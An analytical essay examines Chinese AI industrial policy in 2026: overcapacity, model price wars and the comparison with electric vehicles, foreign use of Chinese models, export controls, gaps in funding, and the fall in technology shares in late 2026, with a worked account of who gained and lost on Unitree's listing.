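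Yet the average price of Chinese models nearly doubled in 2026, to 1.80 euros per million tokens. *Chinas KI-Modelle kosten 2026 fast doppelt so viel wie im Vorjahr* (Dobler, 2026) takes this figure from a report by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. Both can happen if developers cut the price of old models and charge more for new ones. Suppose a developer sells one model at 1 yuan per million tokens. The next year it cuts that price to 0.25 yuan and releases a better model at 3.75 yuan. Its average price has doubled to 2 yuan, although the old model is 75% cheaper.

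Overcapacity is only one influence on prices. Better technology lowers the cost of running a model in any country, and a shortage of chips raises it.

### How far the comparison with electric vehicles holds

According to Wang, subsidies, tax breaks and easily obtained licences created about 500 electric vehicle ventures in China between 2015 and 2019. About 400 closed after subsidies began to shrink and competition intensified in 2020. Sinica's *The Platform State*, a podcast with Angela Zhang and London Business School's Alex Yang, gives a similar figure of more than 400 exits, but counts from 2018. Neither source lists the companies, and some may never have sold a car. Wang also cites analysts who expect only 15 of the 129 remaining electric and hybrid brands to be financially viable by 2030.

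Wang's sales figures for 2025 are consistent, since the 2.26 million battery-electric cars BYD sold are about 38% more than Tesla's 1.64 million. But BYD was already making cars in the 2000s, so it wasn't one of the 500 ventures. It exported just over one million vehicles in 2025, so even if all of them were battery-electric, more than half of its battery-electric sales were in China. BYD passed Tesla mainly because of its home market, although its exports had grown by about 150% in a year.

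The solar panel industry is a stronger example of what Zhang and Yang call "profitless dominance". China controls more than 80% of the supply chain, but many of its manufacturers struggle financially. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank, describes growing concern about idle plants and unsold stock in China's solar and electric vehicle industries.

China built a leading industry in both cases after many investors lost money, but that doesn't show that the losses were necessary. Zhang attributes much of the success in electric vehicles to a rule that reserved subsidies for cars with Chinese batteries. Battery makers learned by producing more, and within about five years their costs were lower than those of Japanese and Korean rivals. Cities helped create demand by offering free parking, access to busy roads and test drives. None of this required 400 car companies to fail, though a price war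 may have forced the survivors to become more efficient.

AI differs from cars in what the survivors keep.

| | Electric cars | Language models | Robots and robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits output | Factories, which China has in surplus | Advanced chips, which China lacks | Factories, and data to train the machines |
| What a survivor keeps | Plants, suppliers and experience | Staff and users, but anyone can run a model it has released | Plants, suppliers and data from machines in use |
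| What a foreign user pays | The price of each car | A fee per token, or nothing to the developer after a free download | The price of a machine or a ride |

Most Chinese developers release their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so a cloud company in Frankfurt can run the model without paying the developer. The advantage then goes to whoever has the cheapest chips and electricity. Chinese companies have some advantage there, because power costs less in China than in many parts of the United States, and an analyst told Gordon that ten Chinese chips cost as much as one Nvidia chip. But the Chinese chips are less powerful, and foreign users who run the model in their own country don't benefit from China's cheaper chips or power.

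AI companies can also respond to cheaper competitors much faster than carmakers can. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI cut the price of one model by 80% and another by 20%, while Anthropic dropped a planned price increase. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) adds that Anthropic had launched a model at half the price of its most capable one. Neither company needed new factories or suppliers to do this. A Chinese price lead in AI may last for months, rather than years as BYD's has in cars.

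The comparison works better for robots and self-driving cars. In Asia Global Institute's *Overcapacity is China’s biggest AI advantage* (2026), Zhang argues that overproduction makes drones, cars and robots so cheap that people use them everywhere, and that each machine gathers data that improves the next. Exports have begun but are small. Wang reports that WeRide has permits for robotaxis in eight countries and runs more than 100 of them in the Middle East, and that the Chinese company Gausium has cleaning machines in European supermarkets.

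### Customers abroad

Foreign use of Chinese language models has grown quickly. Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026) cites data from a third-party platform where Chinese open models' share rose from 1.2% at the end of 2024 to nearly 30% at times in 2025. According to Wang, Chinese models processed more tokens than American ones for the first time in February 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models. In March they made up about 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In one week of July, American companies on OpenRouter used Chinese models for 57% of their tokens.

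Some commentators read too much into these figures. Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, says that Chinese models went from 1.2% of token traffic in 2024 to more than half by the summer of 2026. His starting figure matches the one in Xinhua's report, so it probably describes only OpenRouter. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and that traffic never passes through OpenRouter.

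A share of tokens is also different from a share of sales. In July a million tokens of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek's V4-Pro. If Chinese models supplied 57% of the tokens at Zhipu's price and American models supplied the rest at Fable's, the Chinese developers would receive about a tenth of the money. The real share would be higher, because most American models cost less than Fable. But unlike BYD's customers abroad, who pay for every car, many users of Chinese models pay the developer nothing.

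In October 2026 Beijing proposed restricting some AI exports. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including the transfer of advanced models, but exempts access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reports that restrictions could apply to models with at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count measures a model's size. Kimi K3 and one of Alibaba's models are above that limit. The controls would not cover technology that is already public.

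The exemption for paid services fits Wang's view that Beijing wants foreign customers, but the need to find a market for surplus technology doesn't easily explain the rest of the draft. In July, officials had also discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Beijing seems to want exports only if rivals don't gain valuable technology from them.

Wang's advice to foreign governments is also harder to apply to AI models than to cars. A government can put a tariff on a BYD, refuse a licence to a robotaxi company or block a developer's paid service, but it can't easily tax a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. When Congress began looking into American companies' use of Chinese models, Airbnb replied that it used only a few, all open-source and run through approved American providers. Cutting off such use would take little or no revenue from Chinese developers.

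Restrictions would also cost American companies money. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency company, halved its AI spending partly by moving employees to Kimi and Zhipu's models, and Chinese competition helped bring down American AI prices in August. A government might still accept that cost for security reasons. Wang's recommendation is strongest for robots and vehicles, which cross borders as goods and which China can make in large numbers.

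### Does Beijing want the price wars to stop?

The Politburo has launched a campaign against involution, and Xi Jinping has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition. Industry associations have signed pledges of self-discipline. The government has drafted changes to the Pricing Law to ban sales below cost, arranged a few mergers and made it harder to get approval for new data centres. It has also ordered companies to pay their suppliers within 60 days.

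Wang reports that the campaign has had no meaningful results so far, and that many observers doubt the state will enforce it. She argues that this is because overcapacity serves Beijing's goals by lowering prices and spreading the technology. If she is right, the campaign is evidence of how much waste Beijing will tolerate.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues instead that the price wars continue because Beijing is unable to stop them. Even when the central government wants to control industry, it has trouble overseeing what happens in the provinces. Its decision to deflate the property bubble in 2020 made the problem worse, because property had used much of the country's industrial output and funded local governments. A city that lost its income from land sales can't easily close a factory that pays taxes and wages.

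Document No. 54 supports the Lowy Institute's explanation, at least for investment. A government that welcomed duplication would have no reason to stop counties from setting up new funds. The 60-day rule also imposes a cost on large companies that had been using their suppliers for cheap credit. But the state still gives its funds higher scores for investing in robots and generative AI, which are already crowded fields.

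Beijing may also treat AI differently from cars and solar panels. The state-run Global Times presented the token price cuts of June 2026 as part of a shift to "high-quality growth", although an insider told the same newspaper that DeepSeek was charging barely more than the cost of power. The article isn't policy, but it suggests that officials didn't want the cuts to stop. Cheap tokens help every company that uses AI, and few local jobs depend on any one developer, so Beijing has less reason to object than it does when carmakers sell at a loss.

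In foreign debates, Chinese writers often reject the idea of overcapacity. In the China Daily column *'Overcapacity' claim masks anxiety over China's green edge*, Zhang Monan (2026) argues that Western governments are worried about losing their industrial lead. HKUST's *'Overcapacity’ talk reflects a West irked by China’s industrial rise* adds that Europe asks for cheaper clean energy and then complains when China supplies it. Both have a point about double standards. But if Chinese capacity only matched what the world needed, Beijing would not have to campaign against its effects at home.

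### Is Chinese AI short of money?

Wang says that a lack of funding isn't what holds Chinese AI companies back. Several later reports contradict her. Political Wire's *China’s AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026) quotes the New York Times as finding that Chinese technology companies find it increasingly hard to raise enough money to keep up. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion in its stock market listing in November 2026, nearly twice the funding that ITjuzi counted for all of China's AI companies in the first half of the year.

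According to Yap, who runs the Asian business of the financing firm EquitiesFirst, American AI companies received more than $380 billion of venture funding between 2023 and 2026, and Chinese ones barely a tenth of that. Yap also compares venture investment across all industries in the first quarter of 2026, which was $20 billion in China and $267 billion in the United States. Yap has a commercial interest in persuading start-ups to look for other kinds of finance, but the figures come from Boston Consulting Group and the commentary service Breakingviews.

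The size of the gap depends on what we count. ITjuzi's total of $44.7 billion for half a year is already more than a tenth of $380 billion. ChinaVenture's total for January to May, which includes private equity, averages about $55 billion a quarter, or a fifth of the American figure. By any of these counts, American companies have several times as much money.

A shortage of money undermines Wang's conclusion that restricting funding would achieve little. An analyst told Gordon that Chinese AI labs are short of computing, capital and talent. If so, measures that reduce their capital could slow them considerably, although many could still turn to Tencent or the state. There could still be a bubble, because investors can pay far too much for each share of a company that can't afford enough chips, as they may have done with Zhipu. There could also be waste, since money that goes to a hundred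 similar developers isn't available for one very expensive training run.

Cheng Shi, an economist at the international arm of the state-owned bank ICBC, expects the state's ability to direct capital to become China's greatest advantage in AI, according to China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race*. The state could close part of the gap by concentrating its money on a few developers. But its funds have spread much of their money among many local companies, as we would expect from Wang's account of city governments.

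### The case that waste outweighs the gains

Wang concludes that the system is inefficient at producing returns but "remarkably effective" at industrializing a technology. She doesn't compare the cost with the benefit, so a critic could accept every fact in her essay and still think China made a bad bargain.

Much of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it. If a Chinese city invests in a developer that gives its model away, a company in California can save money by using the model, while the city is left with shares that may be worthless. Similarly, Chinese solar panels give foreign households cheap electricity partly at the expense of Chinese investors. Beijing may value the resulting influence, but it doesn't help the city repay its debts.

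The money also had other uses. Fortune (2024) reports that state funds had begun to require guaranteed returns from managers, which pushed them towards low-risk companies or official priorities. Zhang's study of 280 Chinese cities found that public venture programmes reduced the number of new companies, which suggests that state spending also prevents some businesses from starting. The spending may not buy leadership, either. Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* argues that the United States has lasting advantages in computing and data quality.

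The best answer to the critics is that nobody can tell in advance which company will succeed. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts America's three leading developers with a changing group of dozens in China. Hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before 2025. If each developer had an independent 5% chance of a breakthrough, the chance of at least one would be 14% with three developers and 92% with fifty. But the chances aren't independent if all fifty are building nearly the same model with the same methods. A crowded field is useful when its companies try different things, and Wang's description of the Hundred Model War suggests that many did not.

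### An arena for private companies

Zhang and Yang offer a rival account of the state's role, which Sinica's *China as a Platform State, with Angela Zhang and Alex Yang* summarises as building an arena instead of picking winners. They compare the government to a company such as Apple, which sets the rules for its app store but doesn't make most of the apps. In their account, the state attracts companies to a new industry, sets standards, supplies early customers and lets the companies compete. Many go bankrupt, and the strongest survivors grow.

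Wang agrees with the two professors, Zhang and Yang, about overcapacity but disagrees with them about the importance of state money. Wang argues that the way the state distributes capital explains the boom. Zhang and Yang say that most of the leading companies are private and that the government influences them mainly by means other than funding. For example, it gave Baidu permits for driverless taxis in 2022 and brought together more than 120 companies and institutions to agree on standards for humanoid robots. It has also put humanoid robots to work directing traffic in Shenzhen.

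The state's investment in DeepSeek is their best example. Zhang says that the National AI Fund put in less than 0.3%, but was the only investor to receive voting rights in a round that included Tencent and the battery maker CATL. She thinks the purpose was to learn what DeepSeek was doing and to encourage it to adapt its models to Chinese chips, which would increase demand for them. She believes the real goal is to sell chips, since Chinese developers earn very little from open models. The terms of the deal are largely secret, so this is an informed guess, but it explains why a fund with 60 billion yuan would want so small a stake.

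This account fits language models better than Wang's does. It fits venture funds and chips less well, because the state supplies most of the capital there. The claim that Beijing doesn't pick winners is also too strong. The Shanghai exchange decides which model developers are prominent enough to list without profits, and the Big Fund chose which chipmakers to support. Zhang and Yang acknowledge serious risks, including misguided investment, chronic overcapacity and widespread inefficiency.

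### What could prove the argument wrong

Wang's conclusion is hard to disprove as she states it. She can credit industrial policy if Chinese AI companies succeed abroad, and if most of them fail, she can treat the failures as the waste she expects on the way to success. Zhang and Yang's explanation has the same problem. In their Sinica interview, they treat excessive entry as deliberate overshooting and the campaign against involution as the state correcting the excess it caused. Because their explanation covers both the excess and the attempt to stop it, little could count against it.

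The individual steps are easier to test. If official signals attract investment, investment in a field should surge after the signal. This doesn't seem to be true of language models, where the surge followed ChatGPT, but it might be true of humanoid robots. If delegation through state funds makes investors impatient, companies with state investors should face shorter deadlines than similar companies with only private ones. Comparing contracts within mainland deals could show this, since the same company law would apply to both groups.

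The claim about exports needs a measure of success other than tokens. BYD took the lead over Tesla about five years after the electric vehicle shake-out began, so Wang's comparison implies that by the early 2030s there will be far fewer Chinese model developers, with large revenues from abroad. If foreigners still use Chinese models mostly for free in 2031, the comparison with cars will have failed. So far the number of models has grown. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that the city's 200 or so registered models were 30% of the national total, which implies nearly 700 nationwide. Many are probably specialised versions from the same companies, but the growth doesn't look like a shake-out.

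Success abroad wouldn't be enough to prove that the policy worked, either. Wang says that state-driven funding advanced parts of the industry further than they would otherwise have gone. That claim would be doubtful if the companies earning the most abroad had received the least state money before they succeeded. DeepSeek and Alibaba already suggest this pattern for language models, but state funds backed Unitree before it became famous.

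The quickest test is to watch what investors do when prices fall. A fund that wants robot factories should keep investing after a crash, because the same money buys more of them, while a fund that was counting on a later buyer should stop. If state funds cut their spending as sharply as private ones, it would be hard to argue that they had a different goal. Chinese technology shares had started to fall from their peak before Wang's essay appeared. By late October 2026, a fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026) was predicting that chipmakers and AI suppliers would end up in a price war "just like all other Chinese manufacturers".

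## The fall in technology shares and who bore the losses, July to December 2026

Chinese technology shares began falling in July 2026 and fell for most of the next five months. By 27 October the STAR 50 had dropped 40% in less than four months, and about $480 billion of market value had disappeared, according to The Straits Times. By 26 November Shenzhen's ChiNext index, which tracks growth companies, had fallen by half from its June high.

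The $480 billion includes shares that nobody sold. An investor who bought in 2024 at a third of the peak price still had a gain of 80% after a 40% fall, while one who bought at the peak had lost 40%. Who bore the losses therefore depends on what each group of investors paid and when it could sell.

### Five months of falling prices

The rally had lasted about two years. In May 2026 Zhongji Innolight, which makes optical parts that carry data between data-centre chips, passed 1,000 yuan a share. By 24 August, chip shares had fallen about 30% from their July high and the memory chip designer GigaDevice about 45%, according to 金融界's *宇树科技重挫逾10%股价回撤超44%，市值跌破2500亿元* (2026).

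Unitree listed on 19 August, in the middle of this decline, opening at 1,100 yuan and closing at 845. Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Price "Halves"* (2026) reports that the shares fell more than 18% on the second day and dropped below 550 yuan on the eleventh day. They fell below 500 yuan for the first time on 10 September (快科技's *宇树科技股价跌破500元* (2026)), and the company's market value fell below 200 billion yuan a day later (澎湃新闻's *宇树科技总市值跌破2000亿元，股价跌破490元* (2026)). An 18% rise on 19 October returned its market value to 200 billion yuan, but the shares fell by as much as 10% on the morning of 2 November, according to 每日经济新闻's *宇树科技，盘中下跌10%* (2026).

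By late October AI shares had fallen much further than the wider market. Shares in Innolight and its rival Eoptolink were down roughly 60% from their highs in June and July. Those of the AI chip designers MetaX and Moore Threads had halved since July, and the memory maker CXMT had lost more than a quarter of its value in a month. China's main index of large companies was down about 20% from June. Few investors avoided losses altogether, because AI shares made up 42% of the Chinese market's value, by Goldman Sachs's estimate.

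Borrowed money made the fall worse. An investor who puts up 100,000 yuan and borrows another 100,000 from a broker can buy 200,000 yuan of shares. If the shares fall 40%, they are worth 120,000 yuan, and repaying the loan leaves the investor with 20,000, a loss of 80%. The broker will usually demand more cash or sell the shares well before that point. Such sales push prices down further and put other borrowers in the same position.

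Investors' margin loans fell from 3 trillion yuan in June to less than 2.2 trillion in late November, according to *创业板指数涨11.61%、科创50飙升15.07%* (陈, 2026). Average daily trading fell from 3.1 trillion yuan to about 1.5 trillion over the same period, so anyone who had to sell found fewer buyers.

### Why the price-to-earnings ratios differ

In late October the STAR 50 stood at about 100 times the past year's earnings, down from a high of nearly 250. A month later, 李蕾 (2026), in *国常会一个月两提稳定资本市场，意味着什么？*, gave a ratio of 53. Most of the difference is because the ratio of 53 leaves out companies that lose money.

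Suppose an index contains two companies. One is worth 500 billion yuan and earns 10 billion a year, and the other is worth 300 billion and loses 2 billion a year. Together they are worth 800 billion and earn 8 billion, so the index's price-to-earnings ratio is 100. Without the second company, the ratio is 50.

Without loss-making companies, the index's ratio was 95 in mid-June, which is a better comparison for the 53. The drop from 95 to 53 is 44%, close to the fall in prices, though the June ratio used the previous year's profits and the November one may use more recent ones. With those companies included, the ratio fell from nearly 250 to 100, much more than the 40% drop in the index, so combined profits must have risen by about half. This can happen quickly when losses cancel much of the profit. In the example, the second company could raise the combined profit by a quarter by breaking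 even.

Two reports in the same week of August gave very different price-to-earnings ratios for Unitree, although its share price had hardly changed between them. 金融界 gave 421 on 24 August, and *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week* (Ma, 2026) gave 877 two days later. The higher ratio is based on Unitree's 2025 profit of 278 million yuan. The lower one is consistent with its profit of about 584 million yuan for the 12 months to June 2026, a period that excludes a loss in early 2025. But Unitree's profit before one-off items fell by 19% in the first half of 2026, so the lower ratio makes its business look healthier than it was.

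By late November the ChiNext index traded at 21 times earnings according to 陈, who puts that at the bottom of its range since 2010, and at 25 times according to 李蕾. Both figures are below the 28 that 李蕾 gives for the Nasdaq. These valuations don't look like a bubble, unless investors expected the earnings to disappear. Innolight and Eoptolink, two of the index's largest companies, earn much of their profit from American data centres that might soon stop buying from them.

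### What caused the fall

The Straits Times found no obvious trigger for the fall. Traders blamed high share prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres. Prices had been high for months, so they explain why shares had so far to fall but not why the fall began in July.

Chinese officials emphasised trouble abroad. After a meeting on 27 November, the State Council called for stronger defences against imported risks, and 李蕾 attributes much of the pressure on Chinese technology shares to swings in global ones since early October. Those swings may explain some of November's losses, but they cannot explain the earlier ones. Chinese technology shares had already been falling for three months when the Nasdaq set a record in early October, and by 27 October the Nasdaq was only 6% below that record.

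Doubts about AI spending could still have spread to China before American shares fell. 金融界 reports that investors had begun to question whether companies such as Google would earn enough from their data centres, and that this hurt their Chinese suppliers. A supplier's shares can fall first because a small cut in its customers' spending may remove much of its growth. Fund managers also told 金融界 that too many investors had bought the same shares and were now trying to sell them at the same time.

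American restrictions matter most for Wang's argument, because she advised foreign governments to limit access to their markets rather than to funding. In early August Innolight's shares fell more than 13% in a day on news of American plans. According to the Straits Times, Washington was moving towards banning Chinese suppliers from American data centres. 金融界 describes the plans as limits on exports of data centre parts to China, which is a less plausible reason for the fall because Innolight supplies such parts to American customers.

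The fall in the suppliers' shares gives Wang's advice limited support. The threat of losing a foreign market seems to have contributed to their 60% fall, but it may explain only a small part, since MetaX and Moore Threads, which sell mainly in China, also lost half their value. This comparison is rough because chip designers and optical suppliers differ in many other ways. A lower share price doesn't stop a company from making its product, so the harm to the industry would come later, if the ban took effect and the suppliers couldn't find other customers.

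Reports on Unitree's fall mostly blamed its opening price and the immaturity of the industry, though robot exports are also exposed to foreign restrictions. Investors who paid 1,600 times earnings on the morning of the listing were relying on rapid progress in robotics. The next day, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, told a robotics conference that robots were not yet efficient or versatile enough for factory work.

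### The national team

"National team" is the popular name for state-backed institutions that buy shares to steady the market. The most important is Central Huijin, a state investment company that also holds the government's stakes in large banks. In April 2025, when American tariffs caused a worldwide fall in share prices, Huijin said publicly for the first time that it would act like a stabilisation fund, and the central bank promised to lend to it if necessary. By the end of 2025, Huijin and its affiliates held more than 1.5 trillion yuan of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which own a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

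The Straits Times reports that state-backed investors had sold shares during the rally to restrain prices, while regulators cracked down on borrowing and high-speed trading. Beijing wanted savers to help fund the AI boom by buying shares, but it wanted a "slow bull" market that rose steadily. It would have had little reason to sell if overcapacity and high valuations simply served its goals. But the sales were too small to prevent the boom, and the shares went to investors who were buying near the top.

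Officials reversed course in November. On 6 November a State Council meeting called for better ways to stabilise the stock market. On 22 November regulators cut trading fees, planned to introduce market makers on ChiNext and lowered the minimum deposit for margin loans from 100% of the loan to 80%. An investor with 100,000 yuan could now borrow 125,000 yuan instead of 100,000. The extra borrowing brings in new buying, but an investor who borrowed the maximum would lose 90% of their own money in another 40% fall, instead of 80% under the old rule.

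The second State Council meeting was on 27 November. Its statement promised Huijin ample funds and used the term "national team", which no such document had done before. Officials usually publish these statements after trading ends, but this one appeared during the midday break. By the close, the STAR 50 had risen 15.07% and ChiNext 11.61%, and shares in more than 5,300 companies had gained.

A one-day rise of 15% recovers less than a quarter of a 40% fall, taking an index that dropped from 100 to 60 back up to only 69. Part of the gain soon disappeared. The STAR 50 fell 3.54% on 1 December, to 1,371.68 (金融界's *A股收评* (2026)). It was at 1,383.20 two days later, according to 金融界, and on 4 December it fell another 1.6% while ChiNext lost 4.48% (钛媒体's *A股收评*). That left the STAR 50 at about 1,361, or 4% below its 30 November close, and ChiNext about 7% below its own.

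### Who was buying, and who was selling

李蕾 reports that investors put a net total of almost 800 billion yuan into share ETFs between early October and 27 November. That is more than Chinese venture and private equity funds invested in companies in the first half of the year. About 400 billion went into ETFs that track large companies. ETFs tracking the STAR 50 and ChiNext each received more than 100 billion, and buyers added more as prices fell.

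Only part of this money came from the national team. Mutual funds, brokers, insurers and the social security fund were also net buyers, and households can buy ETFs too. The best sign of state buying is that trading in the large-company ETFs repeatedly surged on days when the market was falling and turned it around. Huijin's share of the 800 billion is unknown.

If all these professional groups were net buyers, the sellers must have been mostly outside them, probably individuals and foreign funds. The fall in margin loans is consistent with selling by individuals, and HSBC found that Asia funds had been selling Chinese shares for three months. The national team's purchases therefore probably let some households sell at higher prices than they would otherwise have received, though still far below those of June.

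Most of the money supported the whole market rather than AI. Even the money that went into technology ETFs bought existing shares, so it went to the previous owners instead of funding the companies' research. Buying existing shares is a weaker form of industrial policy than a guidance fund, which gives a company cash to spend. It helps the industry indirectly if steadier prices let more companies list or sell new shares.

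The purchases may also help create the next bubble. Guo Lei, chief economist at GF Securities, told 陈 that a permanent stabilising mechanism gives investors something to rely on and makes extreme losses seem less likely. Investors who believe this should be willing to pay more. A state buyer with ample funds also makes it more reasonable to count on a later buyer, as players in the bubble game do. But the protection has been limited so far, since the national team did not prevent a 40% fall in the STAR 50.

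Regulators also promised to address some of the causes. *国常会盘中定调，资本市场下一步怎么干？* (胡萌, 2026) reports that they would keep "pseudo-technology" companies off the exchanges, encourage more reasonable offer prices and restrain speculation in new shares. They also said they would support good technology companies' listings, provided the market stayed stable. That condition matters to venture funds, which lost their main exit when regulators restricted listings in 2023.

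### What reached venture capital

Lower share prices reduce what venture funds can pay for unlisted companies. Suppose a fund expects our robot maker to list at 18 billion yuan and wants to triple its money. Ignoring later dilution, it can value the company at up to 6 billion today. If the expected value at listing falls to 9 billion, that limit falls to 3 billion. An investor who expects lower prices in early 2027 gains by waiting, while a founder who expects the same has good reason to ask investors to commit to the next round now.

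Robot funding had already fallen in the third quarter, and large deals then became much rarer. Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Investment Cools in Fourth Quarter* counts 70 rounds between the start of October and 18 November. Only two, by StarDust Intelligence and FAIRINO, raised more than 1 billion yuan, compared with 25 in the first half of the year. That is a drop from about one a week to about one every three and a half weeks. The total number of rounds fell less sharply, from about 14 a week in the third quarter to 10.

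Leading private investors cut back the most. HongShan made no investments in the field after September, and IDG Capital and Hillhouse made one each. Investors still funded companies that make sensors and robot hands, or that have definite customers. Liu Wuyue, whose sensor company Bluepoint Touch had just closed a funding round, called the slowdown a healthy adjustment. He may be right, but he was considering another round by the end of the year and so had a reason to reassure investors.

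AI funding in October depended heavily on a few very large deals. DeepSeek alone was seeking at least $12 billion, more than twice what all embodied AI companies raised in the third quarter. Hong Hao, a Hong Kong fund manager, expected the fall in share prices to stop many companies from listing, which would leave their investors waiting longer to sell their stakes.

If state funds mainly want factories and technology, they should keep investing while private funds retreat. There are some signs of this. On 18 November, Yicai Global's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups* reported that CM Venture Capital had agreed with development zones in Hohhot, in northern China, and Liuyang, in Hunan province, to set up new yuan funds. Hohhot has cheap electricity, which could attract makers of chips and new materials. A city that chooses industries to suit its local advantages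 is more interested in production than in resale.

But framework agreements are only plans, and the national figures cover too long a period to test the idea. The amount registered by new funds for young technology companies rose 169% in the first ten months of 2026, according to 央视财经's *重量级定调！国常会首提“国家队”，释放重要信号* (2026). Most of those months came before the worst of the fall, and a newly registered fund may not invest for a year. Testing the idea requires comparing how much state and private funds invested in companies after September, and those figures are missing.

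### Who held the flower at Unitree

We can work out roughly what most groups of shareholders paid from Unitree's documents. 中新经纬's *宇树身后，站着京沪深等地国资* (2026) lists how much local state funds invested and how many shares they held when the company went public. Shenzhen Capital Group and its related funds, which first invested in 2022, paid about 92 million yuan for 9.3 million shares, or roughly 10 yuan a share. Two Beijing funds paid about 13 yuan in 2024, and a Shanghai fund paid 11.

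智东西's *宇树IPO，捧出90后千万富豪天团，王兴、雷军赚翻了* (2026) gives Unitree's valuation in its June 2025 funding round, the last before the listing, as 12.7 billion yuan. Private investors in that round therefore paid about 35 yuan a share. The company then sold shares to the public at 150.8 yuan.

According to Unitree's listing announcement, only 30.09 million shares, or 7.44% of the company, could trade at first. Gasgoo reports that 85.28% of these, or 25.7 million shares, changed hands on the first day for a total of 23.16 billion yuan, so buyers paid an average of about 900 yuan a share.

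The table values each group's shares at 494 yuan, the price on 19 October when the company was worth 200 billion yuan.

| Group | Price paid per share | Earliest sale | Position at 494 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen state funds | About 10 yuan | August 2027 | 50 times cost, on paper |
| Shanghai state fund | About 11 yuan | August 2027 | 45 times cost, on paper |
| Beijing state funds | About 13 yuan | August 2027 | 38 times cost, on paper |
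| Investors in the June 2025 round | About 35 yuan | August 2027 | 14 times cost, on paper |
| Founder | Unknown, but very little | Probably August 2029 | A third of the company, worth about 67 billion yuan on paper |
| Strategic investors in the offering | 150.8 yuan | August 2027 | 3.3 times cost, on paper |
| Offering investors who sold on the first day | 150.8 yuan | 19 August 2026 | About 6 times cost, in cash |
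| First-day buyers | About 900 yuan | 20 August 2026 | Loss of about 45% |
| National team | Unknown | Any time, but a large sale would lower prices | Unknown |

The early state funds are very unlikely to lose money on Unitree. Together, the funds from the three cities invested about 332 million yuan and held shares worth almost 14 billion yuan in October. The Beijing funds, which paid the most, would lose money only if the price fell below 13 yuan, more than 97% below October's level. But their gains will remain on paper until at least August 2027.

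Yin Fangming, a private investor, profited from an even smaller stake. He was Unitree's first outside backer and paid 2 million yuan for 15% of the company in 2016. He later sold his direct holding but kept an interest through a partnership that owned 2.76% after the listing. 智东西 credits him with the partnership's entire stake, worth 1.69 billion yuan at the offer price, but he is one of its limited partners and may own only part of that stake.

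Selling early can also be a mistake. In 2024 an existing shareholder sold the Shanghai fund its shares for 15 million yuan. By October 2026 they were worth about 674 million.

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, owns about a third of the company. Original shareholders must wait either 12 or 36 months before selling, and a controlling founder normally has to wait 36. 新浪财富汇's *宇树科技IPO造富* (2026) reports that Wang and nine core employees also accepted a 36-month lock-up on the shares they bought in the offering. His wealth therefore depends on what Unitree is worth in 2029, so he has more reason than most investors to care about its robots.

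The people and institutions that received tradable shares in the offering made the largest cash gains. On the mainland, investors cannot sell shares until the trading day after they buy them, so nearly all the shares that changed hands on 19 August must have come from those who got them in the offering at 150.8 yuan each. These sellers paid about 3.9 billion yuan for shares they sold for 23.2 billion, a gain of about 19 billion. Institutions and individuals who won the draw shared this gain in unknown proportions.

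First-day buyers would have lost about 10.5 billion yuan by 19 October if they had all kept their shares. Many had probably sold before then, in which case later buyers bore part of the loss. Some first-day buyers were probably institutions, but small investors dominate trading in China. The price would have to rise by more than 80% from 494 yuan for the average first-day buyer to break even.

First-day buyers of Unitree shares paid earlier buyers, not the company, so their losses cannot count as a cost of building the industry, even if the industry succeeds.

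State backing may still have encouraged people to buy. Chen Wensheng, a small business owner in Hainan, told The Straits Times that he had joined the rally partly because companies such as Unitree seemed to have official support and had state-backed funds as shareholders. He and his friends lost money. A household can infer from a state fund's name on the shareholder list that the government likes the company, but not that the fund paid 10 yuan a share and the household would pay several hundred.

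### Losses elsewhere in the market

Unitree is an unusually favourable case for the state because the company succeeded. State funds that backed failed robot companies may have lost everything they invested. But if Shenzhen Capital Group could sell its Unitree shares at October's price, its gain would cover the complete loss of about 90 investments of 50 million yuan each.

The national team's position is harder to judge because it buys ETFs rather than shares in a single company. It sold during the rally and bought after large falls, which is normally profitable, but the amounts and prices are unknown. Its early October purchases were probably still at a loss in late November. Huijin may accept such losses because its purpose is to steady the market.

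Private funds that bought into unlisted companies near the top may have large losses they have not yet recorded. Our robot maker's first investor paid 20 yuan a share and its second paid 54. If the next investor offers 27 yuan, the first still has a gain of 35%, but the second has lost half its money. Until that funding round happens, the second investor may go on recording its shares at 54 yuan. If the founder and investors all dislike the new price, they can delay the round for as long as the company has cash.

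The second investor may also try to pass the loss to the founder through a redemption clause. Unitree's listing spared its founder this risk, but founders of similar companies will face it if regulators slow listings again. Few founders could pay in full, so the fund will still bear much of the loss. Where a fund repays its private limited partners first, the city that invested alongside them will bear most of that loss.

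In listed companies, the main losers are therefore likely to be people who bought late, after state and private funds had invested at much lower prices. In unlisted companies, they are more likely to be late-stage funds, the cities that agreed to protect private investors, and founders who promised to buy back shares. Losses on listed shares have already appeared in their prices, but most of the other losses will emerge only when companies need new money or funds reach the end of their terms. CNA's *Has China's AI bubble burst?* (2026) reports that analysts do not think the downturn necessarily threatens China's AI ambitions, which depend more on whether new investors will pay for research and factories than on earlier investors' losses.
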